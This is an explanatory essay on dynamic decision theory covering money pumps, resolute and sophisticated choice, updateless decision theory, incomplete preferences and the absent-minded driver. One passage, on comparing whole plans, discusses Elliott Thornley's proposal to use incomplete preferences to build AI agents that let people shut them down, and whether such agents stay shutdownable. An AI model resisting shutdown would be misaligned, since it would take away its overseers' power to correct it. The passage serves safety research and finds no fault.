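Another worry is that sophisticated agents reason backwards from choices they may never face. An agent that has just done something irrational might reasonably stop trusting itself to be rational later. Gustafsson avoids this difficulty by designing the pump so that the agent's recommended choice, paying the $10, ends the problem at once. The argument requires only that the agent stays rational, and expects to, at nodes it can reach without choosing irrationally.

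The pump does assume separability, since the agent compares only the gamble and the $3,000 when it considers the second trade. A newer money pump, from Elga and Gustafsson's *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (2026), makes a similar assumption. It applies to people who would rather bet on known chances than unknown ones. Suppose someone prefers a bet that a fair coin landed heads to a bet that extraterrestrial life exists, and a bet that it landed tails to a bet that no such life exists. They are about to learn whether the two match, which they do if the coin landed heads and there is life, or if it landed tails and there is none.

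If the person learns that the facts match, the heads bet and the life bet pay in the same circumstances, as do the tails bet and the no-life bet, so the person is indifferent within each pair. If they learn that the facts do not match, the heads bet pays whenever the no-life bet does, and the tails bet pays whenever the life bet does. They must then find the life bet at least as good as the heads bet, or the no-life bet at least as good as the tails bet. Either way, they lose at least one of their original preferences, and Elga and Gustafsson show that a trader can exploit this.

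Their proof assumes that once someone has learned something, only results that are still possible affect their preferences. They consider this undemanding. If you know that the winning lottery number is 5 or 18, for example, you can compare two tickets without checking what they pay on other numbers. The assumption is persuasive for tickets, but Machina denies it, so the pump will not persuade someone who already takes into account risks they have borne.

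### What does a resolute agent do at the node?

Gustafsson defends separability largely by asking how an agent could be resolute. Suppose the agent reaches the choice, still prefers the $3,000, and gambles anyway. Its preferences are supposed to reflect everything it cares about, so Gustafsson thinks acting against them is irrational.

Perhaps adopting the plan changed the agent's preferences, and it now wants to gamble. It then escapes the pump, but only by giving up the preferences that the pump was designed to discredit. Or perhaps adopting the plan made the agent unable to take the $3,000. But people can usually depart from their plans. If the agent could remove its later options, doing so would be another option at the start of the tree, much like paying to be bound, and it might also have a price.

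The most natural suggestion is that the agent cares about keeping to its plans. Gustafsson replies that the agent's reasons for adopting the plan may no longer apply, and that having adopted it is not itself a reason to keep to it. He compares an agent that wants to avoid being money-pumped for its own sake to one that cares about sunk costs.

In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Thoma (2018) questions the premise that an agent must act on its preferences between lotteries. Instrumental rationality is taking good means to one's ends, so we need to know which of the agent's attitudes define its ends. Thoma considers two answers.

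Suppose the agent's ends include facing the lotteries it likes best among those now available. Taking the $3,000 at the node then serves its ends, and the fact that it previously had different lotteries to choose from does not count against that choice. An agent with ends like these might even want certainty so much that it would accept less money whatever happened. We could not call that irrational either, so a sure loss of $10 would not be evidence of irrationality.

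Suppose instead that the agent's ends concern only outcomes, such as how much money it gets. The sure loss is then a real failure. But an agent that wants only money can reasonably choose either the $3,000 or the gamble, because neither clearly serves that end better. Thoma gives the example of the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and must decide whether to give up 40 of them for a coin toss that might win 100. Either choice seems rational. The agent in the tree can therefore keep the $10 and take the gamble when the time comes, even though it has some preference for the $3,000.

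Neither answer requires the agent to adopt separable preferences. Gustafsson would deny that an agent may act against a preference that includes all its concerns. For an agent that wants only money, though, Thoma's position seems better, since it is hard to name a goal that the gamble fails to serve. But the argument only permits resolute choice. If both options are reasonable at the node, the agent can also abandon its plan and take the $3,000, unless it has paid to prevent itself from doing so.

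### Is an intention a reason to act?

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, an agent is offered a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin the next afternoon, whether or not they then drink it. When the afternoon comes, most of the usual reasons for keeping to a plan are absent, because whether the agent gets the money is already settled and nobody is relying on them to drink.

A sophisticated chooser foresees that it will not want to drink, so if it cannot intend to do something it is sure it will not do, it gets nothing. A resolute chooser forms the intention, gets the million and drinks. A naive chooser might do best by sincerely intending to drink, collecting the money and then changing its mind.

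If forming an intention were in itself a reason to act on it, people could create a reason to do anything by deciding to do it, even to drink the toxin on a whim for no money. That is hard to accept, and Gauthier's defence of drinking does not assume that intentions create reasons in this way. As Gustafsson describes the rationale, the agent compares carrying out the plan now with what it could have expected if it had never adopted the plan. A million dollars and a day of illness are better than neither, so the agent should drink. This reasoning does not support drinking on a whim, which brings the illness without the money.

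The test separates cases that earlier arguments grouped together. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller who has reached town gets 9 by paying and would have got 0 without a plan to pay, so paying passes. In counterfactual mugging after tails, paying leaves the agent $100 down, and it could have expected $0 without the plan, so paying fails even if the agent had resolved before the toss to pay. The test therefore supports keeping a plan only when the plan has turned out well enough on the agent's actual branch.

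Gustafsson objects that by the afternoon the agent can no longer choose never to have adopted the plan. It can now keep the million and stay well by not drinking, so drinking achieves nothing. The objection seems right about the toxin. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay can accept it and still point to a difference between the cases. The driver responds to whether the hitchhiker would pay, while the billionaire responds only to the agent's state of mind at midnight. If an agent could honestly intend to drink and later decline, it would lose nothing by declining.

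### How resolute choice differs from updateless decision theory

Resolute choice and UDT can both require an agent to do something it would reject on a fresh evaluation. A resolute chooser keeps to a plan it has adopted, while a UDT agent carries out the best plan even if it never adopted it. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent learns of the game only after the coin toss, so a resolute chooser has no plan to keep.

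In Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), having resolved on a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it. An agent that resolved on an inferior plan should instead follow the plan that was actually best by its initial probabilities, whereas a resolute chooser keeps to the plan it judged best at the time.

UDT and resolute choice also address different sources of conflict. UDT maximises expected utility, so an agent that follows it cannot have the conflicting preferences in the money tree: it prefers either the $3,000 or the gamble, both in advance and at the node. Resolute choice is useful to agents that rank lotteries in some other way, or whose preferences will change. UDT departs from ordinary expected utility reasoning when something elsewhere in the tree depends on what the agent would do at the node.

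| Situation | Resolute chooser | Agent that follows UDT |
|---|---|---|
| Money tree, at the choice | Gambles, if it planned to | Takes the option with the higher expected utility, as planned |
| Counterfactual mugging, having resolved to pay | Pays | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging, first heard of after tails | Refuses | Pays |
| Toxin, having intended to drink | Drinks | Drinks only if the million depended on whether it would drink |

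The first column follows McClennen's account. A resolute chooser that also applied Gauthier's test would refuse to pay after tails in both versions of the mugging.

### Statistical rules that look wrong once the data are in

Researchers sometimes choose a rule for interpreting their data before they collect any. One popular standard for choosing the rule is minimax regret. A rule's regret is how far its expected result falls short of the best available, given the facts. Since researchers do not know these facts, they choose the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest. Lim and Park (2026) show in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that researchers may want to abandon such a rule when they see the data.

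In the main example, which comes from the econometrician Jörg Stoye, 1,000 people receive an old treatment and it works for 550 of them. Another 100 receive a new treatment and it works for 99. The minimax-regret rule selects the treatment whose number of successes exceeds half its group by more. The excess is 50 for the old treatment and 49 for the new one, so the rule selects the old treatment. Yet the new treatment worked for 99 per cent of its group and the old one for 55 per cent, and the standard error of the difference is only about 2 percentage points.

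The rule's guarantee is an average over all the data sets that might have arisen, including those that did not. Lim and Park ask what someone would have to believe, after seeing these results, for the old treatment to be the better choice. They prove that every belief that supports the rule in this way involves certainty that the treatments differ by about 2.3 percentage points. The data make this extremely implausible.

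The example is extreme, because the rule assumes that a fair coin assigns each person to a treatment, and a coin would almost never produce groups of 1,000 and 100. But Lim and Park also simulated studies of 1,000 people with proper random assignment. The rule still rejected treatments that a standard significance test favoured, and it did so often enough to matter, especially when success rates were close to 0 or 100 per cent.

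Lim and Park propose standards for sophisticated choosers, researchers who anticipate how they will judge each possible data set and choose their rule accordingly. Sophisticated choice seems better here than resolutely giving patients the old treatment, since no predictor rewards researchers for being disposed to do that. Committing to an analysis in advance can still be worthwhile because it stops researchers from picking whichever method gives the result they want.

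### What people do

Experiments can show whether people keep to their plans, but not whether they should. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, split the common ratio effect into four principles of dynamic choice and tested them with real money. Their subjects violated timing independence, the principle that people should make the same choice whether they commit before a chance event or choose after it. Resolute choosers would satisfy this principle, but naive and sophisticated choosers with the usual preferences would both violate it, because they would gamble if they had to commit early and take the sure sum if they chose late. The violation is therefore evidence that people are not generally resolute, but it does not show whether they foresee their change of mind.

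In *Dynamic decision making. What do people do?*, Hey and Panaccione (2011) found instead that most of their subjects were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive or myopic, where myopic means treating the first decision as if it were the last.

Their working paper, *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2009), describes the design. Subjects in Rome each faced 27 problems. In each, they divided €40 between Left and Right, knowing the chance of each. The computer then selected a side at random, and they divided the money they had put there between two further options. A second random draw determined which part they kept. The 27 problems covered every combination of 60, 70 and 80 per cent chances at the three points where a random draw could occur. At the end, the experimenters picked one problem at random and paid each subject what they had won in it.

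Suppose Left has a 60 per cent chance, followed by a 70 per cent chance of Left again, while the split after Right is 60 to 40. Someone who maximises expected logarithmic utility divides money in proportion to the chances. They put €24 on Left, plan to divide it into €16.80 on Left and €7.20 on Right if Left comes up, and still want to do so when it does. This person therefore acts the same way whether they are resolute, naive or sophisticated.

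The types behave differently only if they weight probabilities unevenly. Take someone with the same utility function who follows a rule like Buchak's, but with the square root of each probability in place of its square. They put about €30.09 on Left and plan to put €25.92 of this on the second Left. If they reconsider at the second choice, they prefer €25.17. Even with a distortion as large as a square root, a resolute subject and a naive one differ by only about 75 cents in this problem. Hey and Panaccione ran simulations beforehand to check that 27 problems would be enough to tell the types apart, but the classification still depends on fitting a specific model of preferences to small differences.

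Another difficulty is that paying people for one problem out of 27 encourages them to take each problem seriously only if they treat it separately from the rest. Someone who counts closed branches might see the whole session as one lottery. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden designed their experiment so that the incentives would not depend on any principle of dynamic choice.

Results also vary between designs. In an earlier experiment that recorded both people's decisions and their valuations of the problems, Hey found that most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and that very few were sophisticated. *When Allais meets Ulysses* describes a study in which the same people faced several versions of the common ratio problem. Whether they treated a two-stage lottery like the equivalent one-stage lottery depended heavily on the size of the probabilities. Some apparent changes of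 mind may therefore come from how people combine probabilities rather than from any view about closed branches.

A direct test of separability has to give people the same remaining choice after different histories. Game shows rarely provide this comparison, because lucky and unlucky contestants usually face different prizes. In *Are bygones bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005) designed an experiment to make this comparison, using three separate groups. They point out that history could affect people's choices through their emotions as well as through the kind of preferences Machina describes. For example, someone who takes more risks after a lucky escape may be taking into account the risk they survived, or may just be in a good mood.

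## Should an agent take account of options it has already turned down?

The agent in the money tree could rank any two lotteries, even though its plan conflicted with its later choice. Many people can't rank every pair of options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kay finds neither a six-day beach vacation with her children nor a two-month oil-painting course better than the other. She isn't indifferent between them. If she were, she would prefer a seven-day vacation to the course, because she prefers it to the six-day one, but she doesn't. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences.

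### Abraham at the foot of the mountain

Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, discusses the biblical story of Abraham, whom God tells to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Broome assumes that Abraham can't rank obeying God against saving Isaac, so setting out is permissible. At the foot of the mountain Abraham still can't rank the two, so turning back seems permissible as well. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because the journey has already damaged Isaac's trust in him. Abraham can therefore make two choices that each seem permissible and end up with a worse outcome than if he had stayed at home.

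According to Broome, Abraham's intention to obey gives him no reason to continue, because people can't create reasons just by deciding to do something. Broome thinks intentions instead require a person's attitudes to be consistent with each other. Abraham might meet this requirement by giving up the intention, so it doesn't obviously stop him from turning back.

An agent can also avoid this problem by remembering which options it has turned down. Suppose Abraham follows a rule never to choose an option that is worse than one he has already turned down. By setting out, he turns down staying at home. When he reaches the mountain, he can't turn back, because that is worse than staying at home, but he can sacrifice Isaac, because that isn't worse. He therefore either stays at home or obeys God. This result is grim, but it follows from the assumption that saving Isaac isn't better than obeying.

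The rule never makes an agent choose the worse of two remaining options, as long as the agent knows the tree, can predict its own choices and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The problem would arise if Y were worse than X, and so forbidden, while Z was worse than Y. But then both Y and Z would be worse than X, so the agent would not have turned X down.

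The rule should apply only if the agent has learned nothing relevant since turning an option down. For example, someone turns down $40 for a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, and loses. If a friend then offers them $39, they should take it. Without the qualification, the rule would forbid both accepting and refusing, since $39 and nothing are both worse than the $40 they turned down.

De Oliveira and Lamba (2025) give a similar case in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*. A project needs two rounds of investment, each costing 1, and returns 4 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. A chief executive who invests once and then pulls out loses 1 whatever the conditions, so never investing would have been better. But investing once and pulling out can be rational if good news came before the first round and bad news after it. In a large group of firms, up to two-thirds could rationally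 do this, because the remaining third could offset those losses by completing the project and gaining 2 each.

### Comparing whole plans

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed the rule in a debate about AI. Some writers on AI safety had argued that advanced AI agents will maximise expected utility, because theorems show that any other agent is liable to follow a strategy worse than another available one. Thornley replied that no theorem shows this. For example, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory exactly when they satisfy certain axioms, including completeness, but their theorem isn't about losses. Money pumps do involve losses, but those aimed at incomplete preferences work only if the agent doesn't follow a rule like Thornley's. Thornley has also proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI agents that let people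 shut them down.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, answers critics who thought that such agents would choose strategies that were worse by their own preferences. Petersen starts from a rule for single choices in Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. An agent that follows Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, drops every option that is worse than another, then drops any option that it considers exactly as good as one it has dropped. Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans and has two steps:

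1. Among the plans it can still carry out, the agent keeps those that are acceptable under Bradley's rule.
2. From these, it removes any plan that was worse than another plan available earlier.

The agent may follow any remaining plan. It considers its present preferences first, so it uses its memory only to choose between plans that are already acceptable.

Comparing plans also rules out missed gains. Suppose Kay has booked the six-day vacation and can exchange it for the course, then exchange the course for the seven-day vacation. If she keeps her booking, she hasn't taken anything worse than an option she turned down earlier. But keeping it is a worse plan than making both exchanges, so Petersen's rule excludes it. The rule also handles the coin toss without an exception. If utility equals money, tossing the coin and accepting $39 after a loss has an expected value of $69.50, so that plan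 is better than taking the $40.

Petersen proves that agents following this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain if they know the tree. Their preferences don't have to be transitive, but they can't form a cycle that includes a strict preference. For naive choosers, the proof also requires that an event's probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it, which is one of the conditions under which closed branches cancel. Sophisticated choosers don't need this condition, so the result covers them even in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Bradley's rule alone doesn't protect sophisticated choosers, because they would use it to compare options at one node at a time.

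When chance is involved, it is less clear which plans are worse. Suppose there is only a 50 per cent chance that Kay can make the second exchange. If she gives up her six-day vacation, she gets either the seven-day vacation, which is better, or the course, which she can't rank against it. Someone might conclude that she should make the first exchange, since she can't end up with anything she likes less. But if this were enough to make one gamble better than another, Kay's preferences would run in a circle, with each of these better than the next:

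- the two-month course
- a coin toss between a slightly shorter course and the seven-day vacation
- the six-day vacation
- a coin toss between a five-day vacation and a slightly longer course
- the two-month course again

Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend a different test in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. On this test, a gamble is better if it gives the same chances of better outcomes. Suppose someone puts vouchers for the vacation and the course into two envelopes at random and adds $1 to the left one. Kay should then prefer the left envelope, even though she couldn't rank the contents if she saw them. If she turned down the left envelope, the rule about rejected options would forbid her to take the right one, unless she had looked inside.

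### Do the gaps survive?

An agent that keeps avoiding options worse than those it has rejected might gradually start to behave as if it could rank everything. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows the decision tree. Suppose a mule can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

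When an agent discovers new parts of the tree as it goes, it may face two options it can't rank against each other and have to choose one because it has already turned down something better than the other. Petersen proves a limit on how much this restricts the agent's choice in trees without chance events. Suppose the options fall into groups, such as vacations, courses and concerts, and the agent can rank options within each group but not across groups. Then its choice always remains arbitrary between at least as many options as there are groups.

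In the discussion of Petersen's results, a commenter objected that the agent fills in its preferences when it picks a plan and from then on acts as if they were complete. This later behaviour is what matters to someone designing an AI system that people can shut down. Petersen replied that choosing a plan once doesn't reveal a ranking, because the agent might choose differently if it faced the same decision tree again. Petersen also agreed that preferential gaps are not enough to make an agent safe to shut down.

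### Same options, different histories

Suppose two men with Abraham's values stand with their sons at the foot of the mountain. One chose to set out and the other had no choice, but their sons trust them equally little. The rule violates separability because it forbids the first man to turn back but allows the second to, although they want the same things and have the same options.

Gustafsson thinks this is a mistake. Once Abraham has set out, he can no longer stay at home, so that option is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect his choice. If he turns back, he has no reason to regret this second choice, because the alternative he rejected was no better. He has reason to regret his first choice, when he turned down something better than what he ended up with.

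Gustafsson therefore recommends that Abraham stay at home, since setting out can't lead to anything better and could lead to something worse. Gustafsson thinks this holds even if Abraham is certain he won't turn back, because the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent actually does later.

This caution works against the agent in another decision tree that Gustafsson describes. Suppose Kay has booked her vacation, and a trader makes her up to four offers, one at a time, stopping if she accepts one. She knows all the offers beforehand. She can't rank the vacation against the course, and a difference of a dollar or two doesn't change that.

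| Offer | If Kay is cautious | If Kay remembers what she turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 to keep the vacation | Accepts | Refuses |
| Pay $2 to keep the vacation | Might accept | Refuses, because paying $1 was better |
| Exchange the vacation for the course | Would accept | May accept or refuse |
| Exchange the vacation for the course and pay $1 | Might accept | Refuses, because the free exchange was better |

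A cautious Kay reasons backwards. She might accept the last offer, so she would take the free exchange to avoid the risk of paying for it. At the second offer, she might pay $2 or go on and end up with the course. If she refuses the first offer, she could lose $2 and can't get a better outcome than she would by paying $1. So she pays $1 for a vacation she already had. Gustafsson concludes that preferential gaps are irrational. If Kay follows the rule about rejected options, she ends up with the vacation or the course and pays nothing.

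Gustafsson accepts that his argument fails if rationality requires Kay to keep to a plan whenever she doesn't prefer to depart from it. But he sees no such requirement. The only reason against planning to pay $1 for the course was that she could have it for free, and by the last offer she no longer can.

Defenders of the rule can grant that paying would not be irrational at that point. Refusing isn't irrational either, and when neither option is better, Kay has to settle the choice somehow. Two people with the same values and options could choose differently because they tossed coins or had different habits, and nobody would call that irrational. Remembering what one has turned down is also a habit, and it prevents losses.

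The remaining question is whether Kay should be cautious when she knows that she has this habit. Gustafsson argues that refusing to pay $1 and then paying $2 would be irrational as a sequence. Since the second choice is not irrational, he concludes that the first must be, whatever she does next. But he also allows the rationality of a choice to depend on what the agent believes about its later choices. If Kay knows that she will refuse to pay $2, paying $1 gives her no protection. The defenders have the better argument here, because the rule never requires Kay to act against a preference.

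### Cyclic preferences

Remembering rejected options can also protect an agent with cyclic preferences, but with a greater drawback. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a university has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000. This person prefers that offer to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But they prefer the assistant professorship to the full one, because the $1,000 difference in pay is large enough to matter.

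Suppose the dean first asks a sophisticated chooser for $20 to leave their offer of a full professorship alone. If they refuse, he will offer to exchange it for the associate post, and if they refuse that too, for the assistant post. The chooser foresees that they would accept the assistant post at the end, and would therefore accept the associate post before that. They would rather pay $20 and keep the full professorship than become an associate professor, so they pay.

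Someone who follows the rule about rejected options can refuse the first two offers. The rule then forbids the assistant post, because it is worse than the associate post they turned down. They keep the full professorship without paying anything, but they have to refuse a job they prefer to it. Kay and Abraham never have to refuse an option they prefer to the one they have.

The rule can also leave an agent with no permissible option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. But the highest settings are so painful that he would rather have stayed at 0.

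Eventually the next setting is worse than one he has left behind, so the rule requires him to stay where he is. A week later he faces the same choice. Moving up is still forbidden, but now so is staying, because it is worse than the higher setting he turned down the week before. He could instead choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, although whichever one he chose, he would prefer another. On reaching it, he would have to turn down $10,000 that he would rather accept. That is little to give up to avoid a lifetime of agony, but it requires resolute choice, and Petersen's results don't cover preferences like his.

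### A constraint on choice

The rule about rejected options differs from updatelessness, though some commenters call it a form of updatelessness because the agent takes account of something it can no longer reach. An updateless agent adds up utilities across branches, so whether it pays Omega depends on the size of the prize on heads.

Staying at home rules out turning back because staying is better, however small or large the difference. Abraham needs to remember the option he rejected and how it ranks against what he can still do, but he doesn't have to assign it a utility or a probability, or add anything up.

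The rule therefore gives an agent no reason to pay Omega. After tails, keeping $100 is better than losing it, so the first step of Petersen's procedure excludes paying, however large the prize for heads.

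## What if the agent cannot tell which decisions it has already made?

Kay and Abraham know which options they have turned down. An agent with a poor memory may not, and then it can't be sure which branches are still open. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduces a problem in which such an agent seems to have reason to abandon its best plan, although it has learned nothing and wants the same things as before.

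### The absent-minded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. Closed branches are guaranteed to cancel only if the agent remembers what it has seen, and this driver forgets even his own last choice.

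He can't carry out the plan "pass the first exit and take the second", because he can't tell them apart. If he has to do the same thing at both, the best he can do is drive on and get 1. He does better by leaving the choice to chance. If he drives on with probability *p* at each exit, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². The plan's value in advance is

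V(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is greatest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he is on the road and sees an exit. In 300 trips with this plan, he would come to the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so he gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he reconsiders the plan and looks for the best probability *q* of driving on, to use here and at any exit still to come. If this is the first exit, *q* is worth 4*q* − 3*q*². If it is the second, *q* is worth 4 − 3*q*. On average it is worth

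3/5 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*q*) = 1.6 + 1.2*q* − 1.8*q*²

The plan to drive on with probability 2/3 is now worth 1.6, but *q* = 1/3 is worth 1.8. So he wants to change his plan, although he always knew he would come to an exit. The change would be a mistake as a general habit, because a driver who used 1/3 at both exits would average only 1.

He then reconsiders again. If he expects to use 1/3, he will rarely reach the second exit, so his probability of being at the first rises to 3/4 and the best *q* becomes 1/2. With further reconsideration, *q* settles at 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when calculated in advance.

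The conflict is starker if he can't randomise. He plans to drive on, so when he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be either one, which makes leaving worth 2 and driving on worth 1. But if this reasoning is sound, he would have left at the first exit. He must therefore still be at the first exit, where he should drive on.

### Choosing only at the present exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. On their view, the driver can decide only what he does at the exit in front of him. What he does at the other exit is either in the past or a matter for later, and he should take it as given when comparing his options.

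Suppose he is following the best plan, so that he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Leaving now gets him 0 if this is the first exit and 4 if it is the second:

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Driving on past the second exit gets him 1. Driving on past the first takes him to the second, where he drives on with probability 2/3 and goes home with probability 1/3, which is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2:

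3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The options are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

This is how a CDT agent reasons, because the driver's choice here doesn't causally affect his choice at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein describe the same test in their original paper but don't accept that it is the only reasonable one. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask, as an evidentialist would, why a driver who departs from his plan now shouldn't treat this as evidence about what he will do a few miles later, in circumstances that look identical.

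In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, the economist Itzhak Gilboa avoids the question by dividing the driver into two agents. Each is equally likely to act first, and neither controls the other. If both behave alike, they drive on with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein object that nobody would think about a drive home in this way. The two agents can also settle into a pattern where one always leaves and the other always drives on, which is worth 2 on average, more than the driver can get by any plan.

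### Why the best plan passes the test

The two figures of 1.6 are equal for a general reason. Suppose the driver raises *p* slightly at both exits. He comes to the first exit on every trip, and driving on there gains him 4 − 3*p* compared with leaving. He comes to the second on a fraction *p* of trips, and driving on there loses him 3. The plan's value therefore changes at the rate

V′(*p*) = 1 × (4 − 3*p*) + *p* × (−3) = 4 − 6*p*

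On the road, he compares driving on with leaving by using the same gain of 4 − 3*p* and the same loss of 3. He assigns probability 1/(1 + *p*) to being at the first exit and *p*/(1 + *p*) to being at the second, so the advantage of driving on is V′(*p*)/(1 + *p*), which has the same sign as V′(*p*). At the best plan, V′(*p*) is zero, so neither act looks better. In a problem where the best plan is always to drive on, V′(*p*) is zero or positive at that plan, so driving on looks at least as good as leaving.

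Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, in every finite problem of the kind they study, the best plan in advance remains optimal under causal choice at each node, provided that the agent's probability for each location is proportional to how often it expects to be there. Board gives a counterexample in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* for agents who can't sort the situations they confuse into separate groups. For instance, a driver might recognise the first exit when he is at it but be unable to rule it out when he is at the second.

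A plan can pass the theorem's test without being the best, because the slope can also be zero at the worst plan or at one that is better only than similar plans. And if the driver can't randomise, no plan passes. A driver who expects always to leave knows that he is at the first exit and would rather drive on and get 4 by leaving at the next one, while a driver who expects always to drive on would rather leave. Dai makes these points in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a LessWrong post named after the paper by Aumann and colleagues, and asks why the driver shouldn't work out the best plan again at each exit and carry it out. An updateless agent does this, and it doesn't need a view about which exit it has reached.

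### Sleeping Beauty and the driver's beliefs

The proof relies on one way of forming beliefs about one's location, and philosophers disagree about whether it is correct. Their standard example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, making her forget the first waking before the second. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

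Thirders answer one third, because a third of all wakings follow heads in the long run. Halfers answer one half, because she knew that she would wake either way and has learned nothing. The driver's probability of 3/5 comes from the thirder's rule, which counts visits to exits, whereas a halfer counts trips. On a third of trips the driver sees only the first exit, and on the rest he sees both. A halfer would split the probability of those longer trips evenly between the two exits, giving the first exit 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Driving on would then be worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so he would abandon the best plan.

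*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) shows that a probability can sensibly change when nothing new has happened. A car comes to two identical junctions in turn and leaves the road at each with probability 1/2. Its passenger has no control over it and can't tell the junctions apart. At the start, he gives a probability of 1/4 to reaching the end of the road, but at a junction he gives 1/3. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end therefore has an expected loss of $5 at the start and an expected gain of $3.33 at a junction. Both figures are right. Buying a ticket at every junction has an expected gain of $5 even when he calculates it at the start, because he buys more tickets on the trips that go further. For the same reason, the driver values his plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 on the road.

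Piccione and Rubinstein take no firm view on which rule is right, but they give an argument against the halfer's. In terms of Sleeping Beauty, suppose that each time she wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer who considers each bet separately accepts, since she expects to gain 5 cents. But after tails she accepts twice and loses $2, so she loses 45 cents on average.

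However, a halfer who assumes that she will do the same at every waking will foresee the double loss and refuse. A rule for beliefs therefore can't be judged apart from what the agent takes itself to be choosing. For the driver, each combination leads to a different probability of driving on, shown here with its value in advance:

| What the driver thinks he is choosing | Counting visits (thirder) | Counting trips (halfer) |
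|---|---|---|
| What to do at this exit only | 0.67, worth 1.33 | 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| What to do at every exit, with his belief about where he is held fixed | 0.44, worth 1.19 | 0.50, worth 1.25 |
| What to do at every exit, with his belief changing to match | 0.53, worth 1.28 | 0.67, worth 1.33 |

The best plan survives in two cases. A thirder can follow it by reasoning causally, and a halfer can follow it by reasoning evidentially.

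Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, defend the answer of 0.53. They argue that when the driver sees an exit, he learns that he has not already taken the first exit and ended up on the dangerous road. Updating on this gives him the thirder's probabilities. They then choose *p* to maximise his expected payoff at the moment he sees an exit, which is (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*). They also prove that any other way of updating would let a bookmaker sell him a set of bets on which he is sure to lose money.

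The proof supports the thirder's probabilities, but it doesn't show that the driver should maximise this particular quantity. Aumann and colleagues use the same probabilities, and a driver who follows the 2/3 plan can hold them without losing to the bookmaker. As a commenter on *The Absent-Minded Driver* points out, the formula counts a trip twice if it passes both exits, although the trip pays only once. It therefore gives the average payoff per exit seen, which the driver can raise by seeing fewer exits, even though he then gets less per trip. He wants the best payoff per trip, so the lower figure of 1.28 counts against this answer.

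### Suspecting that one is the prediction

The driver doesn't know which of two exits he is at. An agent facing Newcomb's problem might be unsure of its location in a less obvious way, because it may be the predictor's simulation. Neal uses this possibility to defend CDT, and Cooper and colleagues ask how far the idea extends.

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that it is the real participant or the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the opaque box. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by

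½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

A CDT agent with these beliefs takes one box, and would do so even if it thought there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it was the simulation. The calculation assumes that the agent cares what the real participant wins, even if the agent is the simulation.

Cooper and colleagues also consider a less accurate predictor, which is right 75 per cent of the time. They model it as tossing a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, because the agent makes one choice after heads and two after tails. A thirder gives a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer gives 1/4. Both take one box when the prize is $1 million. If the prize is only $2,500, the plan of taking one box still has the higher expected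 value, $1,875 against $1,625. A causal thirder follows that plan, since 1/3 × $2,500 is more than 2/3 × $1,000, but a causal halfer takes both boxes, since 1/4 × $2,500 is less than 3/4 × $1,000.

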